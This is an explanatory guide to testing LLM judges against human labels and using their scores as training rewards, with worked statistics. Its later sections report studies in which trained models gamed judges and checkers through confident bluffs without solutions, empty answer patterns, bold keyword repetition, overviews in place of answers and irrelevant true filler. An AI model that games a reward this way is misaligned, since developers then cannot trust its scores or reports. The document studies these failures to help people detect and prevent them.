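A judge returns a verdict even when it can't do the check, so a developer has to compare its verdicts with people's to find out how reliable the judge is. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge tested it against human judgement.

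A full test has six steps:

1. Write the criterion, including what to do with borderline cases.
2. Have people label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Measure how far those people agree with each other.
4. Compare the judge with the labels they settle on, counting each kind of error separately.
5. Run the judge again on the same answers, and with changes that shouldn't affect the verdict.
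6. Repeat the test when the judge, its prompt or the answers change.

### Writing the criterion and labelling a sample

Suppose a company doesn't allow its customer service model to promise refunds. "We will refund you today" clearly breaks the rule, but people might disagree about "I'll make sure you aren't left out of pocket". The developer should settle such cases in writing before anyone labels a reply, and give the same text to the human labelers and the judge. Otherwise some of the judge's apparent errors will occur only because it and the labelers used different versions of the rule.

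The sample needs to include unusual answers as well as typical ones. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the researchers drew 15 outputs from each of nine models for each kind of score, so that a model with many borderline outputs couldn't dominate, and spread them across the judge's possible scores. The experts who labelled the outputs saw neither the model's name nor the judge's score. Hiding the score matters because Thakur and colleagues' assessors agreed with GPT-4o much more often when they saw its label first. Because this kind of sample overrepresents borderline cases, the judge's error rate on it won't match its error rate in normal use.

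At least two people should label part of the sample independently. For *MCJudgeBench*, Lee and colleagues had three annotators label the same tenth of the data, and Cohen's kappa between pairs ranged from 0.81 to 0.93. People agree less on some criteria. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate sentences from 1 to 7 and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for many raters and graded scores. Alpha was 0.86 for positivity and 0.68 for toxicity. The judges also matched people less closely on toxicity, where 83% of the set-ups missed the human average by more than half a point on a typical sentence, compared with 3% for positivity. If people agree poorly on a criterion, the developer should either rewrite it before paying to test a judge or leave it to people.

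A developer should hold back part of the labelled sample until the judge's prompt is final. Repeatedly changing the prompt to fix errors on one set of answers will produce a prompt that suits those answers in particular. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that systems for building judges rarely separate the answers used to revise the prompt from those used to test the judge.

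### Why raw agreement misleads

A judge can agree with people most of the time just because most answers are fine. *MCJudgeBench* contains 653 constraints that people labelled "yes" (met), "partial" or "no". They labelled 555 of them "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would match their labels 85.0% of the time.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 |
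| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85.5% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 |

Eight of the 11 set-ups tested were less accurate than always answering "yes". Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy of any judge, but it labelled only about five more constraints correctly than that constant answer did. Always answering "yes" gets an F1 of 0.92 on "yes" and 0 on the other two labels, for a macro-F1 of 0.31. The set-ups all had clearly higher macro-F1 scores than this, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest.

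The judges did best on "yes", worse on "no" and by far the worst on "partial". Most of them labelled partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial", so training on their labels would give full credit for partly met constraints. But the benchmark has only 33 such constraints, so a judge's success rate on them has a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points. If a partly met constraint should earn nothing, it makes sense to merge "partial" with "no".

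Leaving out difficult items can also inflate an agreement figure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three public benchmarks, including MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of chatbot answers. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Every other judge had a similar gap. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77 if "first", "second" and "tie" were equally common. The agreement figure excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains much of the difference.

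A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where judges must pick the correct answer instead of the preferred one. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least one benchmark of each kind. A developer with a specific criterion will learn more by testing the judge on a sample of their own model's answers.

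A judge can give many of the right labels without checking what the developer wanted it to check. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a family of judges blind to the quality being tested still reproduced 55–67% of the labels in five public test sets. To test for this, a developer can take a reply that follows the refund rule, change one sentence into a promise that breaks it and see whether the verdict changes. The judge should also fail both a polite reply and a rude one that make the same promise.

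### Consistent judges that are wrong

If a judge gives two different verdicts on the same answer, at least one is wrong. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong, since a judge can repeat the same mistake. Shergadwala's judges, for example, almost never changed their verdicts on length, although the word counts they cited kept changing.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each judge scored every answer three times.

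| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from people's average | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between two of them, so differences in taste don't explain the weak correlations in the table. The judges are small and old by current standards, and all the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019. The scores are therefore little evidence about current judges, but they show that a judge's consistency can differ greatly from its correctness.

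Norman and colleagues found that a judge can be highly repeatable and still biased towards one position. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of the judges they tested for it, at 0.992 out of 1. Yet with every pair shown in both orders, about 69% of its choices went to one position instead of 50%. Its kappa on JudgeBench was the third lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder version of the same problem, with a repeat reliability of 0.988 and about 62% of choices going to one position. The team recommends at least three runs and a position test for every judge, and treats a position share above 60% as a failure however repeatable the judge is. Length was much less of a problem, with a correlation with the verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges, although the team tried only one prompt and turned off the reasoning modes of the models that had them.

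Repeat runs are still worth doing, partly because the result depends on the settings. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges' scores could vary so much between runs that they were almost arbitrary. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. The developer should therefore test the judge at the temperature it will use in training, and turn off caching so that the system doesn't return a stored answer.

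*MCJudgeBench* tests the consistency of a judge's labels in two ways. In the first test, each judge labelled every constraint five times at a temperature of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its label at least once on 2.9% of constraints, and Llama 3.2 3B did so on 35.4%. The second test used a temperature of 0 and reordered the constraints, changed their formatting or rearranged the sections of the prompt. This changed between 2.9% and 10.5% of labels, depending on the judge. Llama's figure rises to 27.6% if it includes replies that a program couldn't read. Such replies would also interrupt a training run.

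When rewording the prompt changed whether a label was correct, it fixed a wrong label about as often as it made a correct one wrong. A label that changes with the wording is therefore a sign that the judge is unsure and a good reason to have a person check the answer, but it doesn't show which prompt is better.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend a more detailed rubric and written reasoning for judges that fail a consistency test. The rubric seems safer, since reasoning made repeat runs less consistent for three of the four judges that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it. For Claude Haiku, reasoning raised the share of constraints with unstable labels from 2.9% to 14.1%. If a judge is consistent but its scores are too high or too low, Choi and colleagues suggest rescaling them. Rescaling wouldn't have helped Tiwari's judges, because adding or subtracting points doesn't change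 a correlation.

Agreement between several judges is no substitute for human labels either. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that the majority verdict of 17 judges was wrong on 23.0% of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They introduce a score that uses the judges' confidence and disagreements, but no human labels, to estimate which verdicts are risky. Among the half of the items that it rated safest, 6.2% of verdicts were wrong. The score is therefore useful for choosing answers for human review, but measuring that 6.2% error rate required the answer key.

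Some papers report a reliability coefficient for a whole rubric. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that errors occurring together can raise this coefficient. A developer needs gold labels to measure a judge's two error rates on each criterion.

### How many of a judge's flags are right

Suppose the customer service model writes 10,000 replies and 5% of them promise a refund. The judge catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

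| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a refund | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Keeps the rule | 285 | 9,215 | 9,500 |
| Total | 635 | 9,365 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 95.65% of replies, but only 350 of its 635 flags (55%) are correct. Good replies outnumber bad ones 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 3% of them produces almost as many false flags as correct ones. Training on these labels would penalize 285 good replies and reward 150 bad ones. Having people review all 635 flags would take much less work than having them label 10,000 replies. It would remove the false flags but not catch the 150 promises the judge missed.

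The judge's pass rate is also slightly wrong, at 93.65% instead of 95%. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct it. Let

- p be the true pass rate, the share of replies that keep the rule
- q be the share of replies that the judge passes
- s be the chance that the judge passes a reply that keeps the rule (here 0.97)
- f be the chance that the judge passes a reply that breaks it (here 0.30)

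The replies that the judge passes are a mixture of good and bad ones:

q = ps + (1 − p)f

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = p(s − f), and therefore

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, p = (0.9365 − 0.30) / (0.97 − 0.30) = 0.95. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula the same way and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. The estimator corrects the average without identifying which verdicts are wrong, so it can improve a comparison between models but can't correct training labels.

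In practice, the developer has to estimate s and f from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected pass rate as

[ q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/a + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/b ] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of replies that the judge scored, a is the number of human-labelled replies that keep the rule, and b is the number that break it. Suppose people label 200 random replies and find 190 good ones and 10 bad ones. The 95% margin of error is then 1.96 times the square root of this variance, or 4.1 points. Surprisingly, that is worse than ignoring the judge. The share of good replies among the same 200 human labels has a margin of only 3.0 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also find that the correction beats human labels alone only for some combinations of pass rate and error rates.

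The formula is more useful if the developer can measure s and f once and reuse them. It remains valid when the share of bad replies changes, as long as the judge's error rates on good and bad replies stay the same, but those rates may differ for another model. Suppose a new model also follows the rule in 95% of its replies, but its style makes the judge wrongly flag 6% of the good ones instead of 3%. The judge now passes 90.8% of replies, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives a pass rate of 90.7%. The new model appears more than four points worse than the old one, although both follow the rule equally often.

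Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. For one judge, s − f was 0.53 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on those from Gemma 3. In one of the two subjects tested, reusing error rates reversed the result of a comparison, with a confidence interval that wrongly ruled out the true winner. Because the formula divides by s − f, a weak judge magnifies any mismatch in the error rates more, by about 1.5 times at 0.67 and more than five times at 0.18. Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model before deciding whether to share error rates between them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the error rates into the estimation and allows them to vary between groups of answers.

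### How many answers people need to label

The number of human labels depends mainly on how rare the violations are. To estimate a catch rate c within a margin m at 95% confidence, a developer needs about

1.96² × c(1 − c) / m²

labelled violations. For a catch rate of 70% and a margin of five points, that comes to 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or 323. If only 5% of replies break the rule, people would have to label some 6,460 random replies to find that many, which would cost $6,460 at a dollar each. Accepting a margin of ten points cuts this to 81 violations and about 1,620 replies.

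Most of that effort goes into good replies, and the developer learns very little from these after the first few hundred. Sampling more heavily from the replies that the judge flagged helps only to a limited extent, because the catch rate also depends on the violations that the judge missed, which are scattered among the 9,365 replies it passed.

A separate risk score works better. It could come from a different model or even a search for words like "refund" and "money back". *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses such a score only to set each item's chance of entering the sample, never as a label. Suppose the score puts a tenth of the replies in a high-risk group that contains 90% of the violations. The developer then has people label equal numbers from the high-risk and low-risk groups. Because the low-risk group is nine times as large,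 each violation found there must count nine times as much in the final estimate.

| How the developer picks replies | Human labels for a five-point margin |
|---|---|
| At random | 6,460 |
| By the judge's own flags | About 5,180 |
| By a separate risk score | About 2,320 |

These figures assume a large supply of replies. The second row also assumes the best split between groups, and the third assumes a judge that catches 70% of violations in both risk groups. With the risk score, the sample would include only six or seven violations from the low-risk group, so one or two unusual replies could shift the result noticeably. Skipping that group would still be a mistake. If the judge caught 75% of the obvious promises and 25% of the subtle ones, a sample of only high-risk replies would give a catch rate of 75% when the true rate is 70%.

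Developers can also collect fewer human labels by having people review less where the judge is already reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this reduces labeling most when the judge predicts human ratings much better on some criteria than on others, and when the criteria it predicts well make up most of the work.

Correcting a pass rate requires a different sample from measuring a catch rate. In the refund example, the variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives an ideal sample for correcting the pass rate of about seven good replies for every bad one, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms on good replies. They suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the judge's early results to decide how to split the rest.

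### Combining a few human labels with many judge scores

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to estimate and correct the error in the judge's average score. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) write the corrected average as the judge's average on the answers without human labels plus the average difference between the two scores (human minus judge) on the answers with them.

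Suppose people label a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 replies and pass 190, or 95.0%. The judge passes 187 of the same 200, or 93.5%, so its pass rate is 1.5 points too low. It passes 93.65% of the other 9,800 replies, and adding the 1.5 points gives an estimate of 95.15% for the share of those replies that people would pass.

This can be less precise than human labels alone if the judge is poor, so the refined version gives the judge a weight w:

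estimate = human pass rate + w × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled replies − judge's pass rate on labelled replies)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. Here it is about 0.52, so the estimate is 95.0 + 0.52 × (93.65 − 93.5), or about 95.1%.

The table compares the approaches on the refund example, with the same 200 random human labels each time.

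| Method | Average estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 93.65% | 0.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 95% | 3.0 points |
| Correction formula | 95% | 4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | 95% | 2.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 95% | 2.4 points |

The judge's raw pass rate has by far the smallest margin of error, but its range doesn't include the correct rate. Arawjo describes a real study in which raw judge scores would have produced a false finding, even though the judge had "substantial agreement" with people and the study used several judges, two human raters and a separate validation set. In Arawjo's simulations with graded scores, the risk of false findings was often highest when agreement was almost perfect, probably because there was less random variation to hide a small consistent bias.

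Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem of shared error rates because it normally uses fresh human labels for every model. In Fiedler's simulations, it remained reliable where the correction formula with shared error rates did not. The drawback is the extra labeling work for each new model.

### The limit on saving human labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that the judge's scores can make each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. This holds for any unbiased method that uses random samples and yes/no scores, no matter how many answers the judge scores. For yes/no verdicts, ρ² is the product of two differences. One is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the other is the share of flags that are right minus the share of passes that are wrong:

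ρ² = (0.70 − 0.03) × (0.551 − 0.016) = 0.36

The limit for the refund judge is therefore 1 / (1 − 0.36), or 1.56, so 200 human labels can be as informative as about 310 without the judge. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using for this if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor if it is below 0.2, so the refund judge, at 0.36, falls in between. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but a developer needs far more when violations are rare. If 5% of replies break the rule, 15 random replies will include no violations 46% of the time.

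Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge making at least as many errors as the model it is testing can at most double the value of the human labels. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge makes at least 50 errors. If it catches 20 of the wrong answers, it misses 30, so at least 20 of its errors must be false alarms. The same reasoning works for any number it catches, so at most half of its flags can be right. The second difference in the formula is then at most 0.5. The first can't exceed 1, so ρ² is at most 0.5 and the limit is 2.

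This applies most directly to testing a new model that is better than any available judge. In the team's experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench with yes/no scores, the saving stayed below the limit of 2 except when the leading judges of 2024 assessed Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU, the saving was often far below that limit.

The limit is looser when checking an answer is easier than writing it. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model, each human label can be worth up to four. A judge that compares short answers with a reference may be this accurate, because it can be almost always right about questions that the model often gets wrong. Judges are therefore likely to save the most human labels on the supplied-evidence checks that they already handle well, and the fewest on difficult checks, where human labels are also hardest to get.

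The theorem limits how many labels a developer can save when measuring an average. It doesn't mean that a training run needs half as many human labels as answers, since training can still work when some labels are wrong.

### When to test again

Replacing the judge is the clearest reason to repeat the test, even if the new judge is a later version of the same model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared judges of different sizes in one model family and successive releases in another, and warns against treating an upgraded judge as interchangeable with the old one. Norman and colleagues note that the company hosting a model can also change it without saying so. A developer who relies on a hosted judge should therefore rerun it from time to time on a fixed set of labelled answers, which takes little work because the human labels already exist.

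Changing a judge's model or prompt may change the kind of errors it makes while barely affecting its overall accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models check 600 answers against reference answers, with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the choice of model or prompt rarely affected it much. But switching models changed the share of errors that were wrong acceptances by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a detailed prompt lowered that share by 28.9 points. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 350 errors on 10,000 answers, and a shift of 56.1 points would turn about 196 wrong acceptances into wrong rejections. The accuracy figure is probably slightly too high, because the team treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed on it.

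As the model changes, its new replies need labels too, because the fixed set can't show how the judge handles replies that the model didn't write before. Even if the judge's error rates stay the same, its flags become less reliable as the model improves. Suppose training cuts refund promises from 5% of replies to 1%. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge would now flag 70 real promises and 297 good replies, so only 19% of its flags would be right, down from 55%. A developer who samples a few hundred new replies at each stage of training, including more of the risky ones, can detect this decline and start having people check flags before using them as labels.

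## Training on AI scores without rewarding the wrong thing

A judge can do well on every test in the previous section and still fail as a reward. Those tests measure its errors on answers the model writes before training. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score well only because the judge overrates them, so an error too rare to appear in a test can still lead to reward hacking.

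### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose a model attempts hard questions and gets 30% of them right. The judge passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. But one answer in a thousand contains no solution, only a confident statement that the answer is correct, and the judge passes 90% of these bluffs. The judge's overall accuracy is still 94.9%, and a test on 300 random answers has a 74% chance of including no bluffs.

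A genuine attempt receives an average reward of 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.32, while a bluff receives 0.90. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^(average reward) and then rescales the shares to add up to one. The ratio of bluffs to genuine attempts therefore grows by a factor of e^(0.90 − 0.32), or about 1.79, every round.

| Round | Bluffs | Average reward | Right answers | Judge's accuracy |
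|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.32 | 30.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.33 | 29.5% | 93.5% |
| 10 | 24.8% | 0.46 | 22.5% | 73.9% |
| 15 | 85.7% | 0.82 | 4.3% | 22.1% |
| 20 | 99.1% | 0.89 | 0.3% | 10.8% |

The judge scores each kind of answer the same way throughout, and its accuracy falls sharply only because the mix of answers changes. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. The example is harsh because it assumes the model never gets better at the questions. If the model did improve, genuine attempts would earn more reward and bluffing would spread more slowly.

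Random errors don't have this effect, because no particular kind of answer benefits from them every time.

### Which errors training finds

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's errors a model would exploit. They trained a small model on maths problems, using seven judges that compared its answers with a reference. The six judges they measured had balanced accuracies of 0.93 to 0.99 on the model's ordinary answers. Judges of this kind have also rewarded empty replies.

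The team first taught the model 14 patterns that contain no real solution, each at a low rate. It then calculated what it calls the exposure of each pattern:

exposure = answers per training step × share that use the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1 passing answers per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The first pattern should therefore spread sooner, even though the judge rejects it more often.

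The model exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 33 main runs that started with these patterns. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. The judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but a related judge with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one of three. The more accurate judge was also more likely to accept the empty patterns.

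All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same problem and rewards each according to how far its score is above the others. A bluff that is the only accepted answer of the eight has an advantage of about 2.5, while each accepted answer has an advantage of only about 0.5 if the judge accepts six.

Blocking one pattern may not solve the problem. In four further runs, the team added a rule that rejected one pattern, and each time the model exploited another. However, these patterns were very rare before the team taught them to the model (19 in 174,760 answers), and in three runs without that step the model didn't exploit any. The study is better evidence about which errors spread first than about how often models exploit them in practice.

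Answers that exploit a judge can look ordinary. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems with judges that saw no reference answer. In one example, a model correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

With a judge of 3 billion parameters, acceptance of the smallest model's test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the larger judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Larger judges in the same family were less likely to accept wrong answers, but none of the judges clearly improved accuracy.

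### Training on code-checked constraints

Scoring with code avoids an AI judge's errors but can still reward the wrong thing, because the code checks only part of what the user asked for. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on the constraints in IFEval and 29 new types of constraint. They also built IFBench to test whether models can follow constraints that don't appear in the training data.

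The table shows results for one model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval measures general answer quality by having a judge compare a model's answers with another model's. The last column comes from a run with an extra reward for quality.

| Test | Before training | Constraint reward only | With a quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30.0 |
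| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training on some constraints helped with others, although the model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts. Scores rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on constraints about individual words, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on counting constraints.

More varied training data generally helped. Models did better when they trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints, even though the test prompts have at most three. Models tested on limits of 1 to 20 sentences did worse when they trained on limits of 20 to 40 than when they trained on a range that included the test limits.

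The fall in the AlpacaEval score shows that training also made the model's answers worse. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and also required certain keywords, bold text and at least 972 words. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over, without solving the problem. When GPT-4.1 judged answers to the test prompts with the constraints removed, it gave higher scores to the model from before training.

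To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scores the whole answer. If an answer earns a positive constraint reward, it gains 1 point when its quality score is above a threshold and loses 0.5 otherwise. If meeting the only constraint is worth 1 point, a good answer that meets it earns 2, a string of keywords that meets it earns 0.5, and a good answer that breaks it earns 0.

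Adding the reward restored most of the lost quality but erased most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. The run also used fewer samples per prompt, so the added reward may not explain the whole change. The keyword string still earns more than a good answer that misses the constraint, so the revised reward only partly fixes the original problem. A developer who considers such an answer worthless could give it zero.

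Another 2025 benchmark, from *Agentic Reward Modeling*, is also called IFBench. It tests whether a reward model can pick the answer that follows an instruction better, so its scores aren't comparable with those above.

### Combining code with a judge

An alternative is to reward more of the instruction. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used code to check length, format and keyword constraints, and a judge to check everything else, such as style and content. Its training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints need the judge.

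The code gives 1 if an answer meets every constraint it checks and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judges the remaining constraints the same way, and the reward is the average of the two scores. An answer that meets the word limit but has the wrong tone therefore earns 0.5.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with several versions of this reward. The tests include IFEval, Multi-IF (conversations in several languages) and CFBench (many kinds of constraint).

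| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge, ignoring constraints for code | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code, ignoring constraints for the judge | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

The model rewarded only by code checks scored lowest of the trained models even on IFEval, where code can check every constraint. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because code checks left most of the training constraints unrewarded. On CFBench, the model did worse than with no training. Using the judge for every constraint came within three points of the combined reward, so a developer who can't write code for every simple constraint may lose little, at least with a judge this strong.

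The model's score on AlpacaEval, a measure of general quality, rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment it fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The judge may not explain the difference, because the two models started with very different scores and finished with almost the same one. For a second model that Peng and colleagues trained, the score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

The judge is also slow, taking up about 80% of each training step's time on eight graphics processors. The team trained a judge with 7 billion parameters to imitate QwQ-32B. It needed only one processor, and the model trained with its feedback scored 80.0 on IFEval.

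### Rewards from a checklist

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar reward that uses a separate list of yes/no questions for each instruction. A large model writes the list by looking at several answers of varying quality and noting how an answer could fail. It also gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.

A judge then scores each answer on each question 25 times, also from 0 to 100, and the method averages those scores. If code can check the question, the code's result counts as 0 or 100, and the method averages it with the judge's score. Of two answers, the one with the higher weighted total counts as better. The method keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question and trains on them with direct preference optimisation.

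The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. The first three tests measure how well it follows constraints, and the last two measure general quality. Skywork is a reward model that ranked highly on RewardBench at the time.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
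| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

Training on the judge's scores improved the model modestly on all five tests when the judge used a checklist, but made the model slightly worse on every test without one. One training pair suggests why. A model asked to translate a greeting into Spanish produced one perfect answer and one that mixed Spanish with code and Chinese. Without a checklist, the judge gave both full marks. With a checklist question about whether the translation was accurate and complete, the judge scored the garbled answer 0.

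Skywork was far better for general quality but made the model worse at following constraints on two of the three tests. It was also more accurate than checklists on RewardBench, so accuracy at choosing between fixed pairs didn't predict which signal would improve all five scores. Checklists scored especially low on RewardBench's safety questions (71.4, against Skywork's 93.0), and the paper doesn't recommend them as a substitute for safety training.

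Early versions of the method led to reward hacking. Models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer, which could satisfy many of the checklist questions. To fix this, later versions added a requirement with the maximum weight to every checklist, that the answer address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material and suit the context.

### Why a better judge isn't enough

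Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three other leading models formed a panel that took no part in training. At each checkpoint, the team calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel models rejected.

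This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. In over a third of the errors, the answer met some but not all parts of a multi-part criterion.

Even with a strong judge, training improved answers by the rubric's standard but made them worse in other respects. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

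About 90% of the rubric's weight went to including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. The model could score higher by writing more, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the weights would prevent this, but including criteria that long, unfocused answers fail would be sensible.

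### Rewarding facts without rewarding filler

Fact checks create the same incentive in a different form. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before giving long factual answers. They used VeriScore, the open fact checker from an earlier section, to count the supported claims (F) and all claims (T) in each answer. The full reward has three terms:

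reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

The first term measures precision in the same way as FactGRPO's reward. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra fact worth less than the one before. In the third, B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant and useful. The weights λ and μ control how much the last two terms count.

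An answer that doesn't follow the required layout scores −1. Adding 1 to T slightly favors longer answers, since one true claim on its own scores 0.50, ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98.

The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, far too slow for training. Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds, using 32 graphics processors for the checking alone.

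They then compared different weights, averaging the results over six sets of prompts. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
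| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding both precision and detail gave the highest precision and many more supported claims, the usual measures of factuality, but GPT-4o preferred these answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. The model had added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had no details of his work, then listed facts about immigration law. The 2026 reproducibility study found the same kind of filler claims.

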